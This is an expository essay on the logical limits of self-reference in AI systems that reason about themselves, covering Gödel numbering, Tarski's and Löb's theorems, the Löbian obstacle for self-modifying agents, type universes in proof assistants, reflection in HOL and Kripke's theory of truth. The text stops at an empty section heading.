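# Restricting self-reference in AI systems that reason about themselves

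## How self-reference makes a reasoning system inconsistent

Self-reference is the ability of a language, a theory or a program to describe its own sentences, proofs or outputs. Philosophers have known since antiquity that it leads to paradoxes, and in the twentieth century logicians turned those paradoxes into theorems about what a consistent theory can define and prove. The same theorems constrain AI systems. A system that acts in the world is part of the world it reasons about, so it eventually has to reason about itself. If it can describe its own beliefs, proofs and choices, it can also form sentences that it cannot settle without contradicting itself.

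Suppose a program must answer every question with yes or no and must always be right. Someone asks it, "Will you answer no to this question?" If the program prints "yes", it has not answered no, so "yes" is wrong. If it prints "no", it has answered no, so the right answer was "yes". More memory or a better algorithm would not help. The program can avoid error only by printing nothing. The correct answer is then no, which a bystander can say but the program cannot say without making it wrong.

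Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes the same problem in a physical device. The device has a green and a red bulb and a green and a red button, and each button lights the bulb of the other color. A predictor who knows every fact about the device must announce which bulb will light by pressing the button of that color, so the announcement is always wrong. Syrakos argues that the predictor fails because the announcement helps to cause the outcome, and that someone who never touches the buttons can predict which bulb will light. Syrakos therefore rejects, and seems right to reject, some philosophers' conclusion that even a fully deterministic world is unpredictable in principle. The program is in the predictor's position, because the correct answer to the question depends on the answer the program gives.

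### How a system comes to describe itself

A system's language can allow self-reference even without words like the "you" in the question to the program. Arithmetic has no such words, and its vocabulary covers numbers, addition and multiplication. Yet in 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can describe its own sentences, because sentences can be coded as numbers.

We can give each symbol a number, such as 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", so that the sentence 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. We can then turn the sequence into a single number by using its members as exponents of successive primes. This gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a number too. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that even Robinson arithmetic,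 a theory with seven simple axioms about addition and multiplication, can settle any mechanical question about particular numbers. So there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence that the second codes. Adding "there is a number such that" to the front of this formula gives a *provability predicate*, a formula expressing that the theory proves a given sentence. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable". Below, 'φ' stands for the code number of φ.

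Programs can refer to themselves more directly, since a program's text is already data that a program can read. A program can even produce its own text without being given it, as a *quine* does when it prints its own source code. EECS 70's *Self-Reference and Uncomputability* explains the recursion theorem, which generalizes this. For any program P(x, y), there is a program Q(x) that behaves exactly as P would if its second input were the text of Q. If P runs program y on question x and then prints the opposite answer, Q must print the opposite of whatever Q prints. No answer satisfies this, and Q never prints one because it keeps running itself inside itself forever.

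The corresponding result for theories is the *diagonal lemma*. In a theory containing basic arithmetic, for every property of sentences, there is a sentence provably equivalent to "this sentence has that property".

1. Let B(x) be a formula expressing the property. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code n and writing the number n in place of its variable x. This is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can define it.
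2. Consider the formula B(d(x)). It has a code; call it m.
3. Write m in place of x. The result is the sentence B(d(m)). Call it G.
4. By definition, d(m) is the code of what results from writing m into formula number m, and that is G. The theory can verify this by calculation, so it proves G ↔ B('G').

Informally, *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* takes a phrase of the form "the result of substituting x for 'x' in x has property P" and substitutes a quotation of the phrase into the phrase itself. The resulting sentence describes a substitution that produces that same sentence.

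The lemma guarantees only that G and B('G') provably have the same truth value, which is all that matters for consistency. It doesn't guarantee that they have the same meaning, so the encyclopedia's entry on Gödel warns against relying on the idea that G "says of itself" that it has the property.

### The liar sentence and Tarski's theorem

To let a reasoning system call sentences true, its designers might add a *truth predicate* T and the obvious rule that T('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to satisfy this schema.

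Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "not true". It yields a *liar sentence* λ, for which the theory proves

λ ↔ ¬T('λ').

The rule for truth, applied to λ, gives

λ ↔ T('λ').

Together, these imply that λ is true if and only if it is not. So any theory that contains basic arithmetic and the full schema for its own truth predicate is inconsistent, which is Tarski's theorem. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. For a system that acts on what it proves, this is much worse than a single false belief about λ, because the system can prove that any given action is the best available and also that it is the worst.

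Self-reference can make a reasoning system inconsistent even without negation. One example is Curry's paradox, which can use the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If we assume the sentence is true, then what it states holds, and since its condition is met, Santa Claus exists. This proves that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument could prove any other claim. A version of it still works when "true" is replaced with "provable", but it then produces a theorem instead of a paradox.

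### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Unlike truth, provability is definable in arithmetic, so a consistent theory can have a provability predicate for itself. The difficulty is in what the theory can prove using that predicate. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with G ↔ ¬□G. If the theory proved G, that proof would be a checkable fact, so the theory would also prove □G. But it would also prove ¬□G, from G. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is true. As with the silent program, an outsider who is sure of the theory's consistency can see that G holds, even though the theory does not prove it.

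Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ means that the theory does not prove ⊥, that is, that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own ¬□⊥. This theorem requires slightly more arithmetic than before; the standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which adds the principle of induction to Robinson's axioms.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. A *reflection principle*, □φ → φ, would be stronger and more useful. It says that if the system can prove φ, then φ holds, so the system could rely on its own proofs without going through them again. In 1955 Martin Löb showed exactly when a theory can have this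 principle.

*Löb's theorem: if a theory proves □φ → φ, for its own provability predicate, then it already proves φ.*

The proof needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- (P1) If the theory proves φ, it proves □φ.
- (P2) The theory proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (P3) The theory proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof is a finite object, and arithmetic can check whether it is correct. P2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. P3 means that the theory can prove P1 about itself, and showing this for Peano Arithmetic takes about a dozen tedious pages. The following argument uses these three properties and assumes that the theory proves □φ → φ.

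1. The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "if provable, then φ", gives a sentence S with S ↔ (□S → φ). This is the Santa Claus sentence with "provable" for "true".
2. The theory proves the left-to-right half, S → (□S → φ). By P1, it also proves □(S → (□S → φ)).
3. Using P2 twice to distribute the box, it proves □S → (□□S → □φ).
4. By P3, □S → □□S. Together with the previous line this gives □S → □φ.
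5. The assumption was □φ → φ. So □S → φ.
6. But □S → φ is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1. So the theory proves S.
7. By P1 it proves □S.
8. Lines 5 and 7 give φ.

The assumption enters only at line 5. Everything before it holds for any φ at all, true or false.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥. More generally, a theory can prove the reflection principle □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can already prove, so this form of self-endorsement gives it no new theorems.

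Löb's theorem also has a constructive side, which is part of why it appears in work on AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, explains that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example in which two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Each program can read the other's source code, and each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate rather than wait on each other forever. Let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each program eventually finds the proof it needs and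 cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can verify this, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it then proves φ, and both programs cooperate.

One open question about the result, posed by Levine, is how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. The answer matters for programs that search for proofs with limited resources. The result also depends on how the theory defines provability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. For a consistent theory, the same sentences are provable under this definition and the ordinary one, yet the theory can prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. It can do so because it has a short refutation of ⊥, which under Rosser's definition cancels any longer proof of ⊥. An inconsistent theory could prove the same statement, so the proof gives a system no evidence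 of its own consistency.

### Four abilities a reflective system may want

Versions of the liar paradox arise for truth, belief, choice and proof, but a designer may want the system to reason about each for a different purpose. Distinguishing these purposes helps because a method that gives the system one ability often doesn't help with another.

The most general is *speaking of truth in general*, which means calling sentences true or false without listing them. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) gives the example of a speaker named Jones who asserts that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Jones can mean this, and be right, without knowing what all the assertions were. Without a truth predicate, Jones would have to deny them one at a time and could not deny those Jones had never heard. The same applies to a theorem-proving system describing its own output. If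 the system has a truth predicate, it can express "Everything I prove is true" as one sentence. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel notes, the claim becomes an infinite list of reflection principles, one for each φ.

*Introspection* is having correct beliefs about one's own present beliefs. Suppose a hospital program has no information on whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. To order a test, it has to recognize that it has no belief about the allergy, and this recognition is a belief about its own beliefs. A program without introspection would not recognize that the information was missing.

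Perfect introspection is too much to ask, though. Let β be a sentence equivalent to "the system does not believe β", and suppose the system believes whatever follows from its beliefs. If it believes β and notices this, it believes that it believes β, which amounts to believing ¬β, so its beliefs contradict each other. If it does not believe β and notices that, it believes that it does not believe β. But that is β, so it believes β after all. No consistent system of this kind can therefore be right about its own beliefs in every case. (Kaplan and Montague found a close relative for knowledge, the paradox of the knower, which needs less than the full rule for truth.)

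*Self-prediction* is having beliefs about one's own choices before making them. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019), on agents that are part of the environment they act in, asks how a robot should act when a second robot with the same experiences runs the same source code. If the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a robot that can't form expectations about its own choice can't accurately predict its copy's either, because a correct prediction of one is a correct prediction of both. It has to reason about its copy as it would about a stranger, without the most useful thing it could know about the game. But giving it the ability to predict itself carries the risk shown by the opening question.

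The last case is *self-trust*, which means expecting one's later conclusions, or those of a successor with the same reasoning, to be correct without rederiving them. Suppose a program proves on Monday that a bridge design is safe, keeps the note "proved safe", and deletes the proof to save space. To conclude from the note on Tuesday that the bridge is safe, it needs the step □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove this step only if it can prove that the bridge is safe, so in general it can justify the step only by redoing Monday's work. When the conclusions belong to a more capable successor, whose proofs the program could not anticipate, the program cannot rederive them. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

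A system can have one of these abilities without another. It might know exactly what it currently believes and still have no grounds for thinking that the beliefs it adds later will be true. It might also trust its future theorems completely but be unable to predict what it will do with them.

### Why a ban on self-reference fails

The obvious remedy is to forbid sentences that refer to themselves. The liar is a useless sentence, and nobody would miss it.

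Self-referential sentences are difficult to ban because nothing in the language marks them. The diagonal lemma uses only numbers, addition and multiplication, and G is an ordinary, if very long, statement about numbers, so banning the word "this" would not exclude it. To prevent such sentences entirely, a designer would have to weaken the arithmetic, for example by removing multiplication. The resulting theory is complete, and a mechanical procedure can decide every sentence in it. But it cannot even define the prime numbers, and a system confined to it could not reason about computer programs, including its own. Kripke concludes that self-referential sentences are "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself". In a system that runs code, withholding a program's source text from it does not prevent self-reference either, because by the recursion theorem the program can still reconstruct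 the text.

Inspecting sentences is also not enough to identify the paradoxical ones, because whether a sentence is paradoxical often depends on circumstances. Jones said that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Suppose that this was the only thing Jones ever said about Watergate, that Nixon said "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate were evenly split between true and false. Then Jones's remark is true if and only if it is false. If Nixon had told two more lies about Watergate, most of his assertions would have been false either way, and the same remark would simply have been true. Kripke concludes that no syntactic or semantic "sieve" can separate the bad cases from the good, and that a theory of truth has to allow for the risk that ordinary statements turn out to be paradoxical.

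A ban on self-reference would also exclude harmless sentences and miss at least one paradox. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is merely false. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself provable, and Löb's theorem shows that this sentence is provable, without paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes a paradox due to Stephen Yablo in which no sentence appears to refer to itself. It consists of an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence were true, all those after it would be untrue. But then the next sentence would correctly state that the ones after it are untrue, so it would be true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence is true. But in that case the first sentence correctly states that all the later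 ones are untrue, so it is true. Philosophers still dispute whether the list contains hidden self-reference, but a rule against sentences that mention themselves would allow it either way.

One kind of ban on self-reference does work. Instead of a predicate that applies to the codes of sentences, a designer can make "the system knows that" an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. The simplest logics of this kind have no equivalent of the diagonal lemma, so the liar sentence never forms. According to the encyclopedia's entry on self-reference, this safety reduces expressive power. The system can still express that it knows particular things, but it loses the general means of talking about sentences that made the paradox possible, which it would need to express something about everything it knows.

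"Restriction" therefore covers more than prohibition, as the designers' options for handling the opening question show. They could give the program a language in which nobody can pose the question, which limits what can be said. They could allow the question but drop the rule that either yes or no must be correct, which limits the rules that hold. They could accept an answer such as "no, with probability one half", or one that is right only to within a small error, which limits how exact the program's beliefs are. Or they could stop demanding an advance proof that every answer the program will ever give is correct, and instead ask for a justification of each answer as it comes.

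The main positions combine these limits differently. Some arrange truth or provability in levels. Others keep a single truth predicate with weaker rules, or replace truth with probability. The rest, which start from agents and computation, are reflective oracles, logical induction, and proof-based agents that justify each step separately.

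## Theories that speak only about the levels below them

The oldest way to keep a system that reasons about itself consistent is to divide its language into levels and let each level describe only those below it. Tarski proposed this in the 1930s and defended it for a wider audience in *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944). The liar paradox arises only when a language contains its own truth predicate and the ordinary laws of logic hold. Tarski considers it superfluous even to discuss the consequences of changing logic, and instead gives up languages that contain their own truth predicate. He thinks scientists lose little by this, because most of science is not about sentences, and anyone who wants to discuss the sentences of one language can do so in another.

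The designer of a reasoning program might well accept the same trade-off. The program keeps classical logic, so existing mathematics and proof search methods work unchanged, and every sentence it can write is either true or false.

### The liar at each level

Let L0 be the language of arithmetic, with no truth predicate. L1 adds a predicate T1, meaning "is a true sentence of L0", with the rule T1('φ') ↔ φ for every sentence φ of L0. L2 adds T2, which does the same for every sentence of L1, including those that contain T1. Each later language extends the previous one in the same way, and we can try to write the liar sentence in each.

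- In L0, we cannot write it, because by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences of arithmetic.
- In L1, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ1 with λ1 ↔ ¬T1('λ1'). A contradiction would also require T1('λ1') ↔ λ1. But λ1 contains T1, so it is not a sentence of L0, and the rule does not apply to it. Since T1 holds only of sentences of L0, ¬T1('λ1') is correct, and λ1 is simply true.
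- In L2, we can add that λ1 is true, because T2('λ1') holds. This does not conflict with ¬T1('λ1'), since T1 and T2 are different predicates. L2 has its own sentence λ2 ↔ ¬T2('λ2'), which is true for the same reason, and we have to go up to L3 to call it true.

So sentences of the liar's form exist from L1 upward, but they aren't paradoxical. Kripke makes a similar point against writers who read the hierarchy as a ban on self-reference. The hierarchy contains only theorems about what a language with classical logic can define, not prohibitions.

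What a higher-level theory can prove about a lower level depends on its axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, adding only T1('φ') ↔ φ for each sentence φ of L0 to Peano Arithmetic (PA) gives a theory too weak to prove even that, for every sentence of L0, either it or its negation is true. Logicians therefore add general clauses, such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are", and extend induction to formulas containing T1. The resulting theory proves that every theorem of PA is true, so a system one level up can endorse all of the lower level's theorems in a single sentence. The proof is by induction on the length of PA proofs. PA's axioms are true and its rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line of every proof is true.

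### Towers of theories

Theories can form levels even without a truth predicate. Adding the consistency statement Con(PA) to PA gives a second theory, adding the second theory's consistency statement gives a third, and so on. Each new theory proves that the one below it is consistent. If the axioms of PA are true, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem none of these theories proves its own consistency.

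Consistency is often too weak a requirement for a successor, however. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA), for example, is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA), yet it proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. For each particular number, it also proves that this number does not code such a proof. Logicians call a theory like this *ω-inconsistent*. A furnace controller that reasons in this theory can prove that the plan "heat until a search program finds a contradiction in PA, then switch off" eventually switches the furnace off, when in fact the furnace would run forever.

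The controller lacks *soundness*, the property that whatever a theory proves is true. To approve a successor that acts on its own proofs, a system needs the reflection principle □φ → φ for the successor's theory, at least where φ is the claim that some action is safe. Consistency is enough if φ is the claim that a checkable event never happens, such as "at no step does the program open the valve". If the successor's theory proved φ and φ were false, the valve would open at some particular step. PA could verify this by calculation, so the successor's theory would prove both φ and its negation. But a consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something will eventually happen, such as the furnace switching off.

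A tower that supports approval in general therefore has to add soundness at each step. Let T₀ now be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom that for every number k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k) holds.

### An agent with n levels

Suppose an agent A₃ reasons in T₃ and takes only actions that it has proved safe. It considers building A₂, which reasons in T₂ and has the same restriction. A₃ can inspect A₂'s design and prove that A₂ will take an action only after proving in T₂ that the action is safe. T₃ contains the principle that whatever T₂ proves is true. A₃ can therefore conclude that everything A₂ does will be safe, without predicting what A₂ will do.

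"Everything A₂ does" includes building A₁, which reasons in T₁, because A₂ must first prove that building A₁ is safe. A₁ can build A₀ in the same way. A₀ reasons in PA, which has no such principle for itself, so the line of successors ends with A₀. An agent that starts with n levels can approve n generations of successors.

Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) compares the supply of levels to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide. Each successor is also a weaker mathematician than its maker. The guide's example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. Every strategy eventually wins. PA can prove this separately for hydras of height 1, of height 2 and of any other given height, but it cannot prove it for all heights at once. T₁ can, because PA proves that it has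 a proof for each height, and T₁ adds that what PA proves is so. A₁ would thus know that every hydra falls, and A₀ would not. (The *Walkthrough* attributes the extra strength to knowing that PA is consistent. That is too little here, since PA + Con(PA) does not prove the general claim either.)

An anonymous reviewer suggested to MIRI simply starting with an enormous n. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answers that finite towers help "in a sense" but miss the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning break down when a reasoner considers itself. It was not trying to run actual arithmetical agents that might run out of levels.

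The reviewer seems right about the engineering. If a controller will be replaced at most a thousand times, a thousand levels are enough, and a proof that a valve stays shut is unlikely to need theorems about the hydra game. But the tower does not explain how a reasoner could justifiably trust another that is as strong as itself or stronger, because each theory in the tower can approve only weaker ones.

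### Type universes in proof assistants

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), two programs that check proofs written in a formal language, already use levels. Such programs are called proof assistants. Every object in them has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, the type of natural numbers, and Nat has the type Type. Type is an object too, so it also has a type. In Lean this is Type 1, whose type is Type 2, and so on without end. Type theorists call these levels *universes*.

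The logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory in 1971 with a simpler rule, that Type has the type Type, but Jean-Yves Girard then showed that this rule leads to a contradiction. One version of Girard's paradox uses well-orderings, which are arrangements of objects in a line with no infinite descending sequence.

1. Let Ω be the type of all well-orderings of types in Type, counting orderings of the same shape as one.
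2. Rank the members of Ω by length. This ranking is itself a well-ordering, and each member A has the same shape as the part of Ω that lies below A.
3. If Type is in Type, then Ω is in Type as well. So Ω, with its ranking, is one of its own members.
4. By line 2, Ω then has the same shape as the part of Ω below Ω, so it is shorter than itself. Repeating this gives Ω > Ω > Ω and so on, an infinite descending sequence, which a well-ordering cannot have.

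With universes, the argument fails at line 3. Ω collects orderings of types in Type, so it belongs to Type 1 and is not among the things it collects. Rocq has an option that turns off the universe check, and with the check off it accepts a proof of a false statement.

Users rarely have to think about the levels. In Lean, they can state a definition for an arbitrary level u, and the program checks it once for all levels. In Rocq, they usually write "Type" without a number. Rocq records which levels must lie below others and rejects a definition if no assignment of levels meets all these conditions.

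Both systems also make an exception for propositions, so that a statement about all propositions is itself a proposition, with no rise in level. Nobody has derived a contradiction from this, partly because the systems limit how a program can extract data from a proof. So a system does not need a new level for every general statement to be consistent, and a strict hierarchy excludes more than it has to.

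### Reflection in HOL

Universes prevent a type from containing itself, but they do not establish that a proof assistant's own proofs are correct. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a principle for this purpose to HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). They prove their theorems in one copy of the logic, outer HOL, and describe a second copy, inner HOL, as data within it. For a given sentence φ, they want to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves 'φ', then φ holds.

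Kumar and other collaborators had already proved in outer HOL that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. A *model* here assigns a set to each type and constant in a way that makes the axioms true. To connect truth in a model with plain truth, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes φ and constructs a model in which the inner constants in 'φ' mean the same as their outer counterparts. The program also produces a proof that 'φ' is true in this model exactly when φ holds. If inner HOL proves 'φ', then 'φ' is true in the model, and so φ holds.

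Outer HOL needs an extra assumption to prove that inner HOL has a model, because of Gödel's second theorem. The assumption is that some type in outer HOL has the size of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* and is larger than HOL's basic type of individuals. Such a cardinal is uncountable and too large to reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by uniting fewer than that many smaller sets. Set theorists study these cardinals routinely, but the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, do not prove that they exist. Kumar's earlier result had assumed a model of set theory, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents deriving that model from a simpler axiom as part of the advance.

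The assumption justifies only one level of reflection, so proofs in inner HOL can use HOL's ordinary axioms but cannot themselves assume the cardinal. Justifying inner proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal requires assuming two in outer HOL, one larger than the other, and justifying proofs that assume n requires n + 1. Nuprl, an older proof assistant, has a version with explicitly numbered levels, in which each use of the reflection rule has a level and applies only to proofs that use the rule at lower levels.

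Fallenstein and Kumar also show how to avoid fixing the number in advance. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) follows from the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals. Each installation uses up one cardinal and one of the t updates, so every generation can use the same requirement. Parametric polymorphism, in the designs for proof-based agents, uses a similar device. The person who verifies the first version must still assume that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, guarantees a model in which this holds.

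The reflection theorems are machine-checked, but the operating system is only an illustration. A reviewer pointed out that the work included no case study and apparently no executable checker for inner proofs. Soares agreed and said the follow-on project had been slow because HOL itself needed development.

The Milawa theorem prover can replace its own proof checker without adding assumptions, because before each replacement it requires only a proof that the new checker can't prove anything the old one couldn't. A user who trusts the original checker can therefore trust all its replacements. However, no replacement can prove a theorem the original couldn't, and trust in the original has to come from outside the system.

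### General claims and the Nixon and Dean example

Levels prevent a speaker from making a claim about the truth of all their own beliefs. Nicolai and Stern (2021), in *Modes of Truth*, discuss the sentence "Everything Mary believes is true". If Mary's beliefs use truth predicates up to T₅, another speaker can make this claim with T₆. If Mary makes it about herself with T₆, the claim becomes one of her beliefs but does not cover itself. An AI system would have the same trouble with "some of my beliefs are false", which its designers may want it to believe more than "all of my beliefs are true".

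Nicolai and Stern call these restrictions "hardly satisfactory" because they do not fit the way people talk. This objection is weaker for an artificial system, since its designers can choose its language. But the designers may still want the system to obey the instruction "correct any false statement you have made", even when some of its earlier statements were about which statements were false.

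In Kripke's best-known objection, John Dean, a White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate scandal, says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each means to include the other's remark. Each speaker's "false" must therefore have a higher level than the other's, which is impossible.

Yet the two remarks often have clear truth values. Suppose Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true. Then Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's remark is true. An ordinary listener could work this out without thinking about levels. Two programs that audit each other's reports could easily produce such a pair, and a system with fixed levels would have to forbid at least one of the reports or narrow its meaning.

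Even a single speaker must pick a level in advance. If Nixon had said "Haldeman told the truth when he said that Dean lied", the level of that remark would depend on what Haldeman and Dean had said. A speaker who calls all of Nixon's remarks false usually doesn't know how high their levels go, and Kripke points out that the statement won't serve its purpose if the speaker guesses too low.

### Infinite and open levels

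A defender of levels can add infinite ones. After T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on comes a predicate T_ω that applies to sentences of every finite level. With it, a speaker can say in one claim that "snow is white" is true, that the sentence saying so is true, and so on forever. Kripke complained in 1975 that the literature had no adequate account of such levels. Logicians have since developed them in detail, but there is always another level above T_ω, so it still doesn't apply to every sentence of the system. Infinite levels also don't solve the problem of Nixon and Dean, because each man's statement would still need a higher level than the other's.

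An agent gains only a little from infinite levels. If it starts with the union of all the theories Tₙ, it can approve a successor at any finite level, so it doesn't have to choose a level until the first replacement. After that, it has only finitely many levels left to descend. Starting higher doesn't change this, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that index such levels, ends after finitely many steps. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman showed that, in a technical sense, towers extended through infinite levels prove every true sentence of arithmetic. But to use an infinite level, a theory needs a program that describes it, and choosing the right program can require already knowing the truth it was meant to help prove.

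The other reply is to leave the level of a claim open, as Rocq does when a user writes "Type". This works for statements that hold in the same way at every level, including most definitions in a mathematical library and the update rule for the operating system. It fails for Nixon and Dean because the levels would have to satisfy both d > n and n > d, a kind of loop that Rocq rejects.

In philosophy, Tyler Burge (1979) developed a version in which the context of an utterance fixes what "true" applies to, so a liar sentence can be true in one context and false in another. In *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Leonard objects with the sentence "This sentence is not true in any context." Burge's defenders could answer that "any context" also has a limited range, but then it is hard to see how they could state their own theory, which is meant to apply to every context.

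Kripke accepts that a statement such as Dean's has a level in some sense, but thinks the level should depend on what Nixon actually said, so that a statement can "seek its own level". Kripke's theory allows this with a single truth predicate, but it leaves some sentences neither true nor false.

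## One truth predicate with weaker rules

People often make claims about all their beliefs at once, including their beliefs about beliefs. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, argues that AI systems need to make such claims too. For example, a block-stacking robot knows where the black, white and dotted blocks are. Someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, and to realize this it has to conclude "I know nothing about the striped block".

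That conclusion generalizes over everything the robot knows. A "knows that" operator cannot express such a generalization, so Bolander makes knowledge a predicate of sentences. Nicolai and Stern give another reason to use a predicate. In "Everything Mary believes is true", "everything" has to cover both the objects of belief and the objects of truth, which is hard to arrange if truth is a predicate and belief is an operator.

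A *type-free* truth predicate applies to every sentence, including those that contain it. The full rule T('φ') ↔ φ is then inconsistent in classical logic, so the designer has to weaken either the logic or the rule.

### Kripke's fixed point

Kripke weakens the logic. T('φ') and φ always have the same status, but both may lack a truth value. Kripke mainly uses the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, to evaluate compound sentences with such gaps:

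- "Not φ" is true if φ is false, false if φ is true, and otherwise has no value.
- "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, whatever the status of the other. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value.
- "Every x is F" is false if one instance is false, true if all instances are true, and otherwise has no value.

The construction then proceeds in stages. At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, T is true of the sentences that were true one stage earlier, false of those that were false, and undefined for the rest. Here are four sentences, where λ is the liar and τ is the "truth-teller", which is equivalent to its own truth:

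| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Every later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | true | true | true |
| T('0 = 0') | no value | true | true |
| λ (liar) | no value | no value | no value |
| τ (truth-teller) | no value | no value | no value |

The sentence 0 = 0 does not contain T, so it is true from the start. T is therefore true of it at stage 1, which makes T('0 = 0') true. The liar sentence λ has the same value as ¬T('λ'). T('λ') has no value at stage 0, so λ has none either, and T remains undefined for λ at every later stage. For the same reason, the truth-teller never gets a value.

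Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, because under the Kleene rules filling a gap never changes an existing value. After infinitely many stages, we can pool all the values and continue. New values cannot keep appearing forever, since the language has only so many sentences. The process ends at the *least fixed point*, where T('φ') and φ agree for every φ, so the language contains its own truth predicate. For arithmetic, reaching that point takes so many infinite stages that no program can do it. An agent would instead use axioms that hold at the fixed point.

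The construction handles Nixon's and Dean's remarks without assigning levels in advance. In the case where an ordinary listener could work out whether each remark is true, Nixon's becomes false at stage 1 and Dean's becomes true at stage 2, provided the two men's other statements do not mention truth.

Kripke's construction also distinguishes the truth-teller τ from the liar λ. If we start with T true of τ, τ stays true and the stages lead to a different fixed point. Similarly, τ stays false if we start with T false of τ. But λ has no truth value in any fixed point, which is how Kripke defines a paradoxical sentence.

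Awkwardly, "λ or not λ" has no value, although it has the form of a logical law. Kripke also allows a scheme by Bas van Fraassen that counts a sentence as true if it is true whichever values we give to the sentences that lack one. This restores the law, but it makes "λ or not λ" true although neither "λ" nor "not λ" is true.

### The Kaplan–Montague paradox

If the designer prefers to keep classical logic, the rule for truth has to give way. It can be split into two weaker principles:

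- *Factivity*: T('φ') → φ. What is true, or known, holds.
- *Necessitation*: from a proof of φ, infer T('φ'). What the system proves is true, or known.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague found in the early 1960s that even these are too much together. In a simple version of their argument:

1. The diagonal lemma gives λ ↔ ¬T('λ').
2. Factivity gives T('λ') → λ.
3. By lines 1 and 2, T('λ') implies its own negation. So ¬T('λ').
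4. By line 1, λ.
5. By necessitation, T('λ'), which contradicts line 3.

If T means "the agent knows", the argument needs less than full necessitation. It is enough that the agent knows arithmetic and logic, knows that everything it knows is true, and knows whatever follows from what it knows. It can then go through lines 1 to 4 itself and come to know λ.

Bolander shows that the robot can run into a similar contradiction without anyone constructing a liar sentence. If the robot knows the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block", then the sentence is true, because knowledge is factive. But the sentence is about the striped block, so if it is true, the robot does not know it, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

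### The Kripke–Feferman theory

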